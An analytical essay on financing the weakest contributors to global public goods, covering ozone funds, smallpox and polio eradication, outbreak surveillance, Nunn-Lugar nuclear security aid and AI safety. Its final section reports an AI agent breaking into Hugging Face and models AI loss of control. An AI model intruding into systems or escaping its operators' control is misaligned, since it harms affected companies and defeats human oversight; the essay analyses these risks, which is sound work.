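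Paying only after the work is done protects the donor but may shut out the poorest recipients, who cannot pay in advance. The Multilateral Fund makes only part of its HFC-23 funding, the part for operating costs, depend on verified destruction. This part is 22% of the total in Argentina and 78% in Mexico. For servicing refrigeration equipment, the fund also holds back the last 10% of the money until the final year of a country's HCFC plan. Such conditions require access for inspectors, which a government may refuse if the work involves secrets, as with nuclear weapons.

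When help is certain, a modest penalty can be enough to make the recipient contribute effort. In the first game above, the recipient gains only 1 by making no effort, so any penalty larger than that would change its choice. But a penalty won't work on a country that is unable to make the effort. It can also discourage honesty, as the threat of closed borders discourages countries from reporting outbreaks. It would be safer to penalise a country for refusing an audit or hiding an outbreak than for reporting bad news.

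An announced end date gives recipients less reason to delay, but it suits help with one-time changes better than help with running costs. A factory that has switched to a new refrigerant has little reason to switch back, but an incinerator costs money to run every year. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the CDM factories would release the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme and stopped destroying the gas. The Kigali Amendment later required destruction as far as practicable, so that it would no longer depend on the price of credits.

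Some help may need to continue indefinitely. The Multilateral Fund has paid for government ozone offices in poorer countries since 1992, at a total cost of about $210 million, or 5% of its approved funding. Disease surveillance also has running costs. If a donor stops paying for it too early, protection falls again for everyone, and the recipient knows the donor will be tempted to resume paying.

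## What paying for weak links achieved against smallpox, polio and outbreaks

Donors that don't want to pay forever can try to eradicate a disease. Once nobody anywhere is spreading it, every country can stop vaccinating against it. Eradication is about as close to a pure weakest-link good as any real example, because a disease that survives in one country can spread back to the others.

Eradication rarely succeeds. WHO's first worldwide campaign, against malaria from 1955, cost more than $2 billion and failed. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, so it suggests what helping weak links can achieve in very favourable conditions.

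### Smallpox

WHO's members voted in 1959 to eradicate smallpox but provided little money. Over the next seven years, about 30 countries stopped its spread. The disease persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa, and in 1967 it still killed 1.5 to 2 million people. WHO launched a stronger campaign that year, after its members narrowly approved $2.4 million a year for it from their dues. The last natural case occurred in October 1977.

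According to the Center for Global Development, international donors provided $98 million, and the countries where smallpox was still spreading spent $200 million. Donors therefore paid about a third of the cost.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, compares the donors' share with the benefits:

1. Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year in infections and vaccinations.
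2. With a discount rate of 3%, a permanent saving is worth 1/0.03, or about 33 times its yearly amount. That makes $45 billion.
3. Dividing by the donors' $100 million or so gives a return of about 450 to 1.

Including the affected countries' $200 million would lower the ratio to about 150 to 1. But those countries would have spent most of that money anyway. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes D.A. Henderson, who led WHO's campaign, as saying that with few exceptions they spent little more on controlling smallpox than they were already spending.

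The United States had no smallpox left at home, but it still had to vaccinate its population and check travellers. Eradication saved it about $150 million a year. Those savings are worth $5 billion by Barrett's method, or 50 times the whole international bill. The United States would have gained even if it had paid for the whole eradication campaign.

Even so, Barrett calls the financing "miserly". The United States gave the most, but the campaign met its needs only after other countries, especially Sweden, increased their contributions. Barrett suggests that the United States hoped others would pay and thought they should, since they would benefit too. The savings were also spread so widely within each country that nobody had a strong reason to lobby for them. This resembles Sandler's game of chicken, in which a country would pay alone if it had to but prefers to wait for someone else. In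 *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) concludes that the campaign very nearly failed.

Most of the weak links lacked the means to eliminate smallpox. India had about as much to gain as the United States, and the campaign cost it only about $17 million a year, but its own earlier attempt had failed because it lacked technical and managerial skill. Henderson found many unproductive health workers and clinics that needed only a little outside help to become effective. Ethiopia had less reason to take part. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that famine was a much bigger problem there than smallpox, which was circulating in a mild form.

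It is hard to say how much of the success the donors' money caused. Smallpox was already declining before 1967, and the campaign improved its methods as well as its budget. A new forked needle made vaccination easier, and from 1973 teams in the last five affected countries focused on finding and containing outbreaks. The money probably helped most by bringing these methods to places that had been unable to use the old ones well.

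### Why polio has been harder

WHO's members voted in 1988 to eradicate polio too. Like smallpox, polio has no animal host in which the virus could survive after people stopped catching it. An earlier campaign against yellow fever had failed because that virus does have one. In most other ways, polio is much harder to eradicate than smallpox.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | Almost everyone infected had a recognisable rash | Most infected people have no symptoms, and laboratories must test stool samples |
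| Vaccine | One dose protected for at least five to ten years | The oral vaccine requires several doses |
| Containing an outbreak | The virus spread slowly, so teams could isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts | The virus spreads much faster, often before anyone notices |
| Ending vaccination | Countries could stop after the last case | The oral vaccine itself can start new outbreaks |

The campaign has still greatly reduced polio. In 1988, polio paralysed about 1,000 people a day and was endemic in 125 countries, meaning it spread there continuously. By 2003, it paralysed fewer than four a day. Caparrós and Finus report that two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone. The third remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

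| Wild polio cases | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 21 | 42 (by 23 October) |
| Pakistan | 31 | 12 (by 4 December) |
| Both | 52 | 54 |

The Afghan figures come from Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), which reports that Afghan officials blame the rise on refugees returning from Pakistan. The Pakistani total for 2025 comes from Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026), which compares it with an estimated 20,000 cases in the early 1990s. Pakistan's numbers have improved this year, but the two countries together have already had more cases than last year. Because people keep crossing the border, neither country can eliminate polio alone.

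The end of the polio campaign has cost far more than the beginning. Cases had fallen by more than 99% by 2003, and spending had passed $3 billion by 2004. Barrett reported that year that the campaign expected to reach zero cases by around 2005. But outside funding reached about $7 billion by 2010, and the total has since grown to roughly $20 billion.

### Why the last countries decide the outcome

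A country may have little reason to finish eliminating a disease. Suppose eradication would save each of 100 countries $20 million a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those savings are worth $667 million to each country and about $67 billion in total. If the last country has to spend an extra $1 billion to get rid of the disease, it loses $333 million overall. The other 99 get no savings until it succeeds, and they could cover its loss for about $3.4 million each.

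Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, uses a model of this kind to show that a promise from the other countries to do their part will not always be enough to get the last country to do its own. The last country's incentive can even weaken as the others succeed, because it then faces less risk of infection from elsewhere, as Barrett explains in a quotation in The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations*.

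Compensation would solve the problem in this example, but money cannot easily solve the problems in the last places where polio persists. In Nigeria's Kano state, local leaders claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility, and refused to take part in a national campaign. The European Union then declined to pay for the national programme because it thought the money would be wasted. During a long halt to vaccination in northern Nigeria in 2004, polio spread through the country and then to ten other African countries, Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. The emergency vaccination campaigns that followed covered an area with more than 300 million people.

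WHO eventually persuaded Kano's leaders to rejoin, and Nigeria has since got rid of wild polio. The episode is better evidence for the weakest-link argument than the COVID-19 studies are, because polio spread to countries that had been free of it. It also shows that losing one region's cooperation can be very expensive for everyone else.

In Pakistan, a large part of the problem is that vaccination teams can't reach some children. Bannu, a district in the north-west, had four of the country's first 12 cases of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026). Pakistan's emergency centre for polio says children there missed vaccination because security problems kept teams away. The country's next campaign aims to reach more than 45 million children, but more vaccine won't help children in places the teams can't enter.

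The reason for a weak link may also change during a campaign. At first, many children go without vaccine because no clinic offers it. Once clinics do, the children still unvaccinated are increasingly those whose parents refuse. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that when a disease becomes rare, parents may fear the vaccine more than the infection. Donors' payments for more clinics and vaccine may therefore stop working.

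### When the vaccine causes outbreaks

The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children shed and can pass to others. This usually helps, because it immunises people the campaign missed. But if many people nearby have no immunity, the virus can keep spreading and occasionally regain its ability to paralyse.

In 2016, countries stopped using the type 2 component of the oral polio vaccine because wild type 2 virus had disappeared. Vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating in places with low immunity, and outbreaks grew. In 2020, vaccine-derived viruses paralysed more than 1,000 people, while wild virus paralysed 140.

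A poorly run oral polio vaccination campaign can protect many children and still leave a vaccine virus spreading among the rest. This complicates the simple weakest-link formula, which assumes that a little more effort in the weakest country either helps or makes no difference. Rich countries mostly use an injected vaccine that cannot cause such outbreaks, but it costs more and is harder to give.

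It also makes donors' reward less certain. Barrett cites an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year by ending polio vaccination, including $230 million for the United States. If rich countries never feel safe enough to stop vaccinating, they won't get most of that saving. They would still benefit from fewer imported infections, and poor countries would still have far fewer paralysed children. But the argument that eradication pays for itself would be much weaker for donors.

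The United Kingdom has decided to end direct funding for the polio campaign. *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026) reports doctors' warnings that falling vaccination and more frequent detections of the virus in sewers have raised the risk of an outbreak. A donor can therefore stop paying while the disease still threatens its own population.

### Paying for faster detection of outbreaks

Success is harder to judge in outbreak detection than in eradication, which has a clear end point. In 2014, the United States and almost 30 other countries launched the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership to improve how countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Over five years, the United States put about $1 billion into 17 countries in Africa and Asia, paying for laboratories, reporting systems, emergency operations centres and the training of field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks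 on site.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays for similar work. Its first two rounds awarded $885 million to projects covering 75 countries, or about $12 million per country. The fund also says its grants attracted about $6 billion from governments and other funders. Some of that money might have gone to the same work without the grants, so the fund shouldn't get credit for all of it. The Multilateral Fund's estimate of its own effect on the ozone layer has the same weakness.

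Many reports on such programmes compare a country's scores before and after the help. A rise by itself is weak evidence that the help worked. Officials tend to score their own country generously, and may do so even more when a donor is watching. Donors also tend to choose countries in bad condition, often just after a disaster such as the West African Ebola epidemic, and some of these countries would have improved without help.

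A comparison group makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose the average time to detect an outbreak falls from 30 days to 15 in countries that received help, and from 25 days to 15 in similar countries that received none. The help then probably accounts for only 5 days of the 15-day fall. Neither programme assigned its money at random, so even this comparison could overstate the effect of the help if the countries that received it were more determined to improve.

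Better surveillance can also make detection times look worse, because it may show that an outbreak began weeks earlier than people thought, which lengthens the measured delay. It may pick up small outbreaks that nobody would have noticed before, so a rise in reported outbreaks could be a sign of success.

A country can also get high surveillance scores while completely failing to detect a disease. In May 2004, Sudan discovered polio more than three years after its last reported case. Its surveillance indicators had been satisfactory throughout, and laboratories had processed samples from 75% to 90% of people with the kind of sudden paralysis that polio can cause. Some of the new cases had come from Nigeria, but laboratory studies showed that one type of wild virus had been circulating unnoticed in Sudan for more than three years, and another for almost five.

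The indicators measured how well Sudan handled the cases it found, but did not capture the infection spreading among people it did not find. A donor that paid for higher scores would have got them despite this undetected spread.

Some health agencies now use a more direct test called 7-1-7. A country has seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven more to complete the first steps of a response. Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied this test to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries detected 54% of them and reported 71% in time, but met all three targets in only 27%.

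Ethiopia, Liberia and Uganda had all received American money under the Global Health Security Agenda. The results cannot show whether that money made detection faster, because there were no comparable countries without help. But the test measures the result that other countries care about. It also shows whether the delay came from finding the outbreak, reporting it or responding, which gives a donor much more guidance on what to pay for next than a capacity score does.

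### What remains when the money ends

Programmes against a single disease may leave little that helps against others. Critics argued in *Science* in 2006 that WHO should not continue its polio campaign in its existing form. According to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, one of their main objections was that poor countries had to put huge effort into absorbing donors' resources, at the expense of other health work. The critics wanted polio surveillance to become part of surveillance for all diseases that vaccines can prevent.

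In some of the poorest countries, polio vaccination teams were slow to add vaccines for measles and other common diseases, an easy step that would have saved many more lives. This may have been reasonable from a donor's selfish point of view, because a rich country that has eliminated measles gains little from better measles control abroad, whereas polio eradication offered it savings at home.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Success against smallpox gave many governments the confidence to start routine vaccination against several other diseases. When Ebola reached Lagos in 2014, Nigeria used staff and an emergency centre model from its polio programme to trace contacts, and the outbreak ended after 20 cases. This was only one outbreak, and Nigeria might have stopped it anyway, but staff trained to find patients are clearly useful against more than one disease.

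Those people need salaries after the original programme ends. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes a community organiser in northern Nigeria who still gets calls from families long after a polio project ended. The need for such work can outlast the donor's interest. Aid is now falling quickly, and PMNCH's *Global Funding Crisis Deepens* (2026) cites a projection that health aid will fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026.

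Gains can also disappear because a rich country does too little. By 1961, a campaign had largely eliminated *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever, from the Americas. The main exception was the United States, where the campaign had little support. By the 1980s, the mosquito was established in Central and South America again. Foreign aid would not have helped the United States, because it had the money but didn't make the work a priority.

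### The Pandemic Agreement

A treaty could make help for weak links more reliable. WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics, on 20 May 2025. As of December 2026, it is not in force because members must first finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement.

The annex is meant to help with a problem that laboratories can't solve. A country that shares a new virus quickly risks closed borders, and others may use its sample to develop vaccines it cannot afford. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of it free. WHO would distribute these according to need.

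This gives countries more reason to share what they find, but the incentive to report any single outbreak is weak. Most outbreaks never become pandemics, and a country that reports one may still lose trade and tourism. Since WHO would distribute the products by need, a country that reported late could receive as much as one that reported early.

Members had planned to finish the annex by May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September members still disagreed on what countries must do after detecting a pathogen and on which laboratories and databases should take part. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). WHO's *Member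 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

The agreement's financial provisions are less demanding. Members are asked to maintain or increase their own spending as necessary and to raise more money for developing countries. The agreement sets up a mechanism to coordinate the funding but does not specify how much any country must give. Each rich country can therefore ratify it and still wait for another to pay, as donors did with smallpox even when the return was 50 to 1.

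## Helping rivals secure nuclear weapons and materials

A weak link can also be a military rival. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had more than 11,000 nuclear warheads on long-range missiles and bombers in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The United States had long feared that Moscow would use these weapons. It now also feared that Moscow would lose control of them, and that thieves might sell warheads or bomb material to another country or to terrorists.

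Nuclear theft is close to a weakest-link problem if thieves can choose where to strike. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, a bomb needs as little as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Russia has at least 617,000 kilograms of the uranium and 120,000 of the plutonium, in theory enough for almost 40,000 bombs, so thieves could get enough for a bomb from one badly guarded building even if security is good everywhere else. If the thief is instead an employee who can steal only at work, the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks at each site, and improving security at any site helps.

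### What the United States paid for

In November 1991, Congress let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. This became the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, named after the two senators who proposed it. William Perry, a former defence secretary, called it "defense by other means". Its budget was $300 million to $400 million a year until 1998, and $403 million to $475 million a year from 1999 to 2002 (Woolf 2002, *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*). In the mid-1990s, the programme cost roughly a twentieth of the about $8 billion a year that the United States spent running its own long-range nuclear forces.

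The Energy and State departments later ran related programmes. By 2013 all of them together cost about $1.65 billion a year, though much of that went to countries outside the former Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

The Defense Department paid for equipment and contractors to cut up missiles, submarines and bombers. It also paid for armoured blankets and safer railcars for moving warheads, and for a storage facility at Mayak in Russia designed to hold the bomb material from 25,000 warheads. The table shows results up to May 2013, as listed by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

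| | Number in about 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Land-based long-range missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |

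A deactivated warhead is no longer deployed, but it has not necessarily been destroyed. By 2015 Congress had provided about $2.4 billion for eliminating missiles, submarines and bombers in the four countries, or about $320,000 per deactivated warhead. The programme can't be credited with all of the deactivations, because Russia had agreed to reduce its forces under an arms control treaty.

The case for the programme is stronger in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The promise of American aid helped persuade them to give up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, an account by DTRA, the Pentagon agency that carried out the work, reports that all three had done so by November 1996.

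The Energy Department improved security at storage sites, first by installing stronger doors, locks and fences, and then by adding alarms and access controls designed for each site. It finished this work at 25 sites belonging to Russia's missile forces in October 2007, almost two years early, and at 39 navy warhead sites by 2009.

In 2002, other countries agreed to pay more of the cost. The United States pledged $10 billion over ten years, which only continued its existing spending, and the rest of the G8 pledged up to $10 billion, including $2 billion from Russia.

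### Checking how Russia used the help

GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) found that the Pentagon could account for at least 95% of the help it had given. The Pentagon agreed a fixed price for work done by contractors in the recipient countries, and paid only after an American official had accepted each stage. Programme managers visited often, and intelligence agencies supplied further information. Separate audit teams counted the equipment, but they had to give 30 days' notice and could visit each project at most three times a year.

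Russia would not let Americans into its warhead storage sites. Instead, Russian officials photographed the equipment there with American cameras, put an identifying label in every picture, and handed the pictures to a waiting audit team. They moved railcars to other places so that Americans could inspect them.

The 95% figure is less reassuring for equipment than for services. Only $340 million of the $2.5 billion committed by then was for equipment. The missing 5%, mostly equipment at restricted sites, could have been worth as much as $125 million, more than a third of the equipment total. The audits also checked only that equipment was in place and in use, not whether the projects were effective.

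### Whether the help freed money for weapons

Some members of Congress argued that the programme subsidised the Russian armed forces. As with donated vaccines, the help frees only the money that Russia would otherwise have spent on the same work. That is nothing if Russia would have left the old missiles to rust, but if it would have put $30 million of its own into a $100 million job, the help frees $30 million, which Russia could then spend on new missiles.

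In the 1990s, the help probably freed little of the recipients' own money for other uses. Recipient countries said they could no longer afford to destroy the weapons and were falling behind schedule. They had a reason to exaggerate, since claiming to be poor attracted more help (moral hazard), but Russia's economy was in fact very weak. By 2012, Russia could pay for much of the work itself, so the objection that help freed its money for other uses had become stronger.

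Congress tried to limit the problem by banning the use of the money to house retired officers, convert arms factories to civilian work, or destroy conventional weapons. Intelligence analysts also studied whether proposed projects might strengthen the recipients' forces. Some members of Congress wanted to make the aid conditional on Russia's wider military and foreign policy. Opponents replied that Russia would then refuse the aid, keep its nuclear weapons and continue the same policies.

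The evidence of waste is better. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2003 that several projects, including plants to dispose of rocket fuel, had problems partly because the agreements did not clearly define what Russia had to do. Woolf also cites an audit of a scheme to find civilian work for weapons scientists. Russian institutes had received only about a third of the money, and taxes and fees then reduced what reached the scientists.

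### Secrecy at the most sensitive sites

Russian secrecy limited the help in some of the places that needed it most. In 2001 the US Energy Department was improving security for 192 tonnes of bomb material, but GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported that Russia's concerns about secrecy were delaying work on several hundred tonnes more. Russia also kept Americans out of much of its biological weapons complex.

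In 2003, GAO saw little reason to expect better access in the near future, but access to warhead sites did improve. An agreement that year gave Americans some access to the sites so they could plan upgrades, and in 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work. By the end of 2008, the two American departments had finished upgrades at the last 15 warhead sites that Russia had identified.

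As late as 2007, however, GAO found that Russia was still refusing access to two sites with vast amounts of bomb material. The Energy Department's count of "secured" buildings also included some that had received only limited improvements. Such a count may therefore overstate a donor's progress by including buildings with only partial upgrades and leaving out those the donor has never seen.

Russia had some reason to be careful, because an inspector who learns where a site needs more alarms also learns how an attacker could get in.

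### How cooperation ended, and what happened to the upkeep

The agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar programme expired in June 2013. Russia had accepted it in 1992, when the country was short of money. By 2012 Russia had enough money, and its officials reportedly complained that Americans could inspect Russian sites while Russians had no similar access to American ones. The United States had little room to compromise because Pentagon contracting rules required access to check the equipment.

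Russia's defence ministry then withdrew, which ended joint work on missiles and warheads. Work on bomb material continued under another agreement until the end of 2014. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, the United States had imposed sanctions, and Russia had told the United States that it would not extend most of the remaining projects, according to a Stanley Foundation paper. Congress has since largely banned new American funding for this work in Russia.

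The break left some sites unfinished. At one, contractors had not completed several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors. At another, the Americans had agreed to pay $1 million to move the guards' building so the guards could respond faster, but Russia ended cooperation before signing.

In 2010, GAO warned that Russia was unlikely to be ready to maintain the security systems alone by January 2013, the deadline for the handover in American law. Congress moved the deadline to 2018, but cooperation collapsed in 2015.

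American teams had rated 25 sites on their ability to keep the systems working, including whether they trained staff, tested equipment and had spare parts. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ones fell by about half, although many sites still had some low ratings. The teams also remained worried about how quickly guards would respond, whether sites tested their systems, and how seriously staff took security.

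Since then, almost no Americans have visited the sites. Outside experts told GAO that Russia has probably maintained its defences against external attackers, but probably doesn't protect the material well enough against its own employees. GAO also heard that Russian funding was unlikely to have fully replaced the American money. These are informed guesses, and Russia refused GAO's request to interview its officials. When the programme ended, the United States lost both its best source of information about the danger and its means of reducing it.

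### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. It also wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, because a Soviet officer who fired a weapon without permission could start a war that neither government wanted. American officials and scientists therefore explained the general idea to the Soviets.

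In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this with later cases to examine when a country can pass safety technology to a rival. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), his answer depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Simple ideas are easy to share, but more complex technology requires close technical cooperation, in which each side risks exposing its secrets.

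The locks show why. The idea of a coded lock fits in one sentence, and Soviet engineers could use it to design their own without showing the Americans anything. Fitting an American lock to a Soviet warhead would have been much harder:

- Soviet engineers would have had to reveal how the warhead was armed.
- American engineers would have had to reveal how their lock worked, and perhaps how to get around it.
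- Soviet leaders would have had to believe that the lock contained no hidden way to disable their weapons.

By working on equipment together, engineers also learn a lot that they could not learn from a manual. The work at Russian storage sites fits this explanation. A fence is easy to copy, but tracking every kilogram of plutonium requires measuring equipment, databases and trained staff who follow procedures when nobody is watching. American teams spent two decades on this work and still had doubts about testing and staff attitudes.

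Cooperation with China went less far. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker recalls that China came late to nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn, while the United States was eager to resume scientific contacts that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the 1990s, but this work broke down at the end of the decade amid American accusations of nuclear espionage. The United States did not supply China with permissive action links.

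These cases are too few to separate the effects of trust from those of politics. Russia in the 1990s had a longer history of contact with American experts than China did, but it was also weaker, poorer and on better terms with Washington than before.

Donors also had reason to hesitate because a safer arsenal may be easier to use. Suppose a country keeps 10 weapons ready, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of unauthorised use. The total risk is about 1% a year. Locks that cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the total to about 0.1%. But if the country then felt safe enough to keep 50 weapons ready, the total would rise to about 0.5%.

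That is still half the original risk. But the donor would now face five times as many weapons that the other government could fire on purpose, and the codes would not stop that government, because it knows them. Whether the help is worthwhile depends on which danger the donor fears more. The concern is greatest when the country receiving help stores its warheads separately from its missiles, because it might start keeping them together once it has locks.

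### When a rival will accept help

Every successful case involved a shared fear. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted a stolen warhead or an unauthorised launch, and better control over its weapons also served Moscow's interests. But the fear was not enough by itself, since Russia ended the help in 2014 even though its bomb material was still dangerous.

Russia's lack of money explains more of the timing, since the country became much less willing to accept inspectors once it could pay for the work itself. Money mattered less for permissive action links, because the Soviet Union could afford to develop its own locks and needed only the idea. A donor therefore has less influence over a rich rival, though it may still be able to share advice.

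On-site help also required an inspection method that both sides could accept. The labelled photographs were a good compromise because they confirmed that a fire engine or container had arrived without revealing the site's layout. They worked because the Americans needed to check only that an object was there. Photographs could not have shown whether guards were alert or plutonium records were accurate.

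Governments agreed most easily on help that gave the recipient little military advantage, such as cutting up missiles or building fences around warehouses. Locks for weapons were harder to agree on because they could change how a country deployed those weapons. The similar worry in AI is that safety help could also make the recipient's systems more powerful, which is called capability spillover.

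Contacts between experts can help prepare for cooperation before governments are ready for it, a lesson that RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws from the history of permissive action links. American and Chinese experts still have some contact on nuclear security. The two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there, according to NTI (2026). In July 2026, experts from both countries met at the centre for an unofficial dialogue. Experts can share general ideas at such meetings, but foreign engineers need a government's permission to enter a weapons site.

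## Whether the least careful AI developer sets everyone's safety

Someone who wants to misuse AI can choose the model with the fewest safeguards, just as a thief looking for bomb material can choose the worst-guarded building. One careless developer can therefore undo some of the others' work. But some AI safety activities depend much less on the worst performer, so, as with disease control, a donor has to classify the activity before deciding whom to help.

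### What the public-good label covers

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) divides AI safety into three layers. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable AI systems and shared tools such as open-source tests. The knowledge layer is scientific understanding of AI and its risks, and the institutional layer includes rules, standards and plans for responding to incidents. Much of this fits the definition of a public good, including published tests. But a test is of little use without computing power and specialised staff, which are scarce and which those who have them can refuse to share.

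The paper also sorts AI safety by aggregator. It treats standards for assessing safety as a joint effort that needs many contributors, research breakthroughs as best-shot, and basic safety capabilities in every country as weakest-link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. That reason isn't enough to justify the weakest-link label. Greenhouse gases from any country also warm the whole planet, but the warming depends on total emissions, not on the worst emitter alone.

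Blomquist and colleagues have doubts about calling AI safety a global public good. If everyone is responsible for it, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may feel less responsible. Companies may also spend less on safety research if they have to share the results, and poorer countries may see safety rules as an obstacle to their development. States may be reluctant to share safety methods that also make AI systems more capable. The concern about responsibility matters most here, because a programme to help careless developers could distract from the dangers that leading developers create.

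### Sorting AI safety by aggregator

The table gives the closest aggregator for six parts of AI safety. These are judgements, since nobody has measured how the contributions combine.

| Part of AI safety | Closest aggregator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best-shot | Others can use a good method once one group publishes it |
| Preventing misuse | Weakest-link, among models capable enough for the attack | Attackers can choose the least guarded model |
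| Preventing theft of model weights | Weakest-link, if the thief would accept any leading model | Thieves can choose the least secure company |
| Preventing loss of control | Close to summation | Each developer adds its own chance of a disaster |
| Defending software | Best-shot for finding flaws, weaker-link for fixing them | One team can find a flaw for everyone, but each user has to install the fix |
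| Reporting incidents | Weaker-link | Silence leaves others unwarned, but the victim may also report |

Research is close to a best-shot good, but not purely one, because several approaches may be better than one and a published method protects nobody until developers use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Discovering a method and getting every developer to apply it are therefore separate goods, and the second may require helping laggards even if the first does not.

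A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's supervision. If a thief wants one particular model, only its developer's security matters, but a thief who would accept any leading model will target the leading developer with the worst security. The security of companies with weak models hardly matters, because anyone can download a model at least as good for free.

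Strengthening the weakest contributor may also achieve nothing if every contributor is inadequate. RAND, a research organisation, has a scale of five security levels for AI developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had reached level 3, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Companies may have improved since then. But if a gang can break into all of them, raising the worst to the level of the next worst gives no protection against that gang.

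Incident reporting depends less on the least careful developer because more than one party may know what happened. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but could not tell which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then identified its own models as the source. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's brief account with the 23 pages that Hugging Face published. Hugging Face's report partly made up for the brevity of OpenAI's, much as a laboratory in one country can detect a disease that a neighbouring country missed. If the models had done something that no outsider noticed, only OpenAI could have reported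 it.

### Four developers and the chance of disaster

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Suppose four developers have chances of 1%, 1%, 2% and 10% of causing a disaster this way. Suppose too that the chances are independent, so a failure at one developer says nothing about the others. The world avoids disaster only if all four do. If pᵢ is developer i's chance, the total risk is

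R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

With these numbers, R = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 13.6%. This is slightly less than the sum of the four chances, 14%, because the sum double-counts the unlikely cases in which two developers both cause disasters.

| Change | Total risk | Reduction, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | – |
| Halve the worst developer's chance | 8.8% | 4.80 |
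| Halve the other three developers' chances | 11.8% | 1.77 |
| Take one point off the worst developer's chance | 12.6% | 0.96 |
| Take one point off one of the best developers' chances | 12.7% | 0.87 |

If safety were a pure weakest-link good, the total risk would be 10%, and making one of the best developers safer would not reduce it. Here, cutting the risk from one of the best developers by one percentage point reduces the total risk about nine tenths as much as the same cut for the worst developer.

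Reducing risk at the worst developer may be cheaper, or may achieve more. Its risk can fall by up to ten percentage points, while the risk from each of the best developers can fall by only one. Developers also usually take the easiest precautions first, so the worst may still have easy ones left. If halving the risk cost the same at every developer, spending the money on the worst would reduce the total risk 11 times as much as spending it on one of the best. But if the worst developer refuses to change or wastes the help, a donor can still reduce the total risk by improving another developer.

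This result depends on the chances being low. If they were 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%, lowering the highest by ten percentage points would cut the total risk by 6.5 points, while lowering one of the 10% chances by the same amount would cut it by only 0.7. People therefore have good reason to treat a careless developer as a weak link if they think it is almost certain to cause a disaster, but not if they think the chances are a few per cent.

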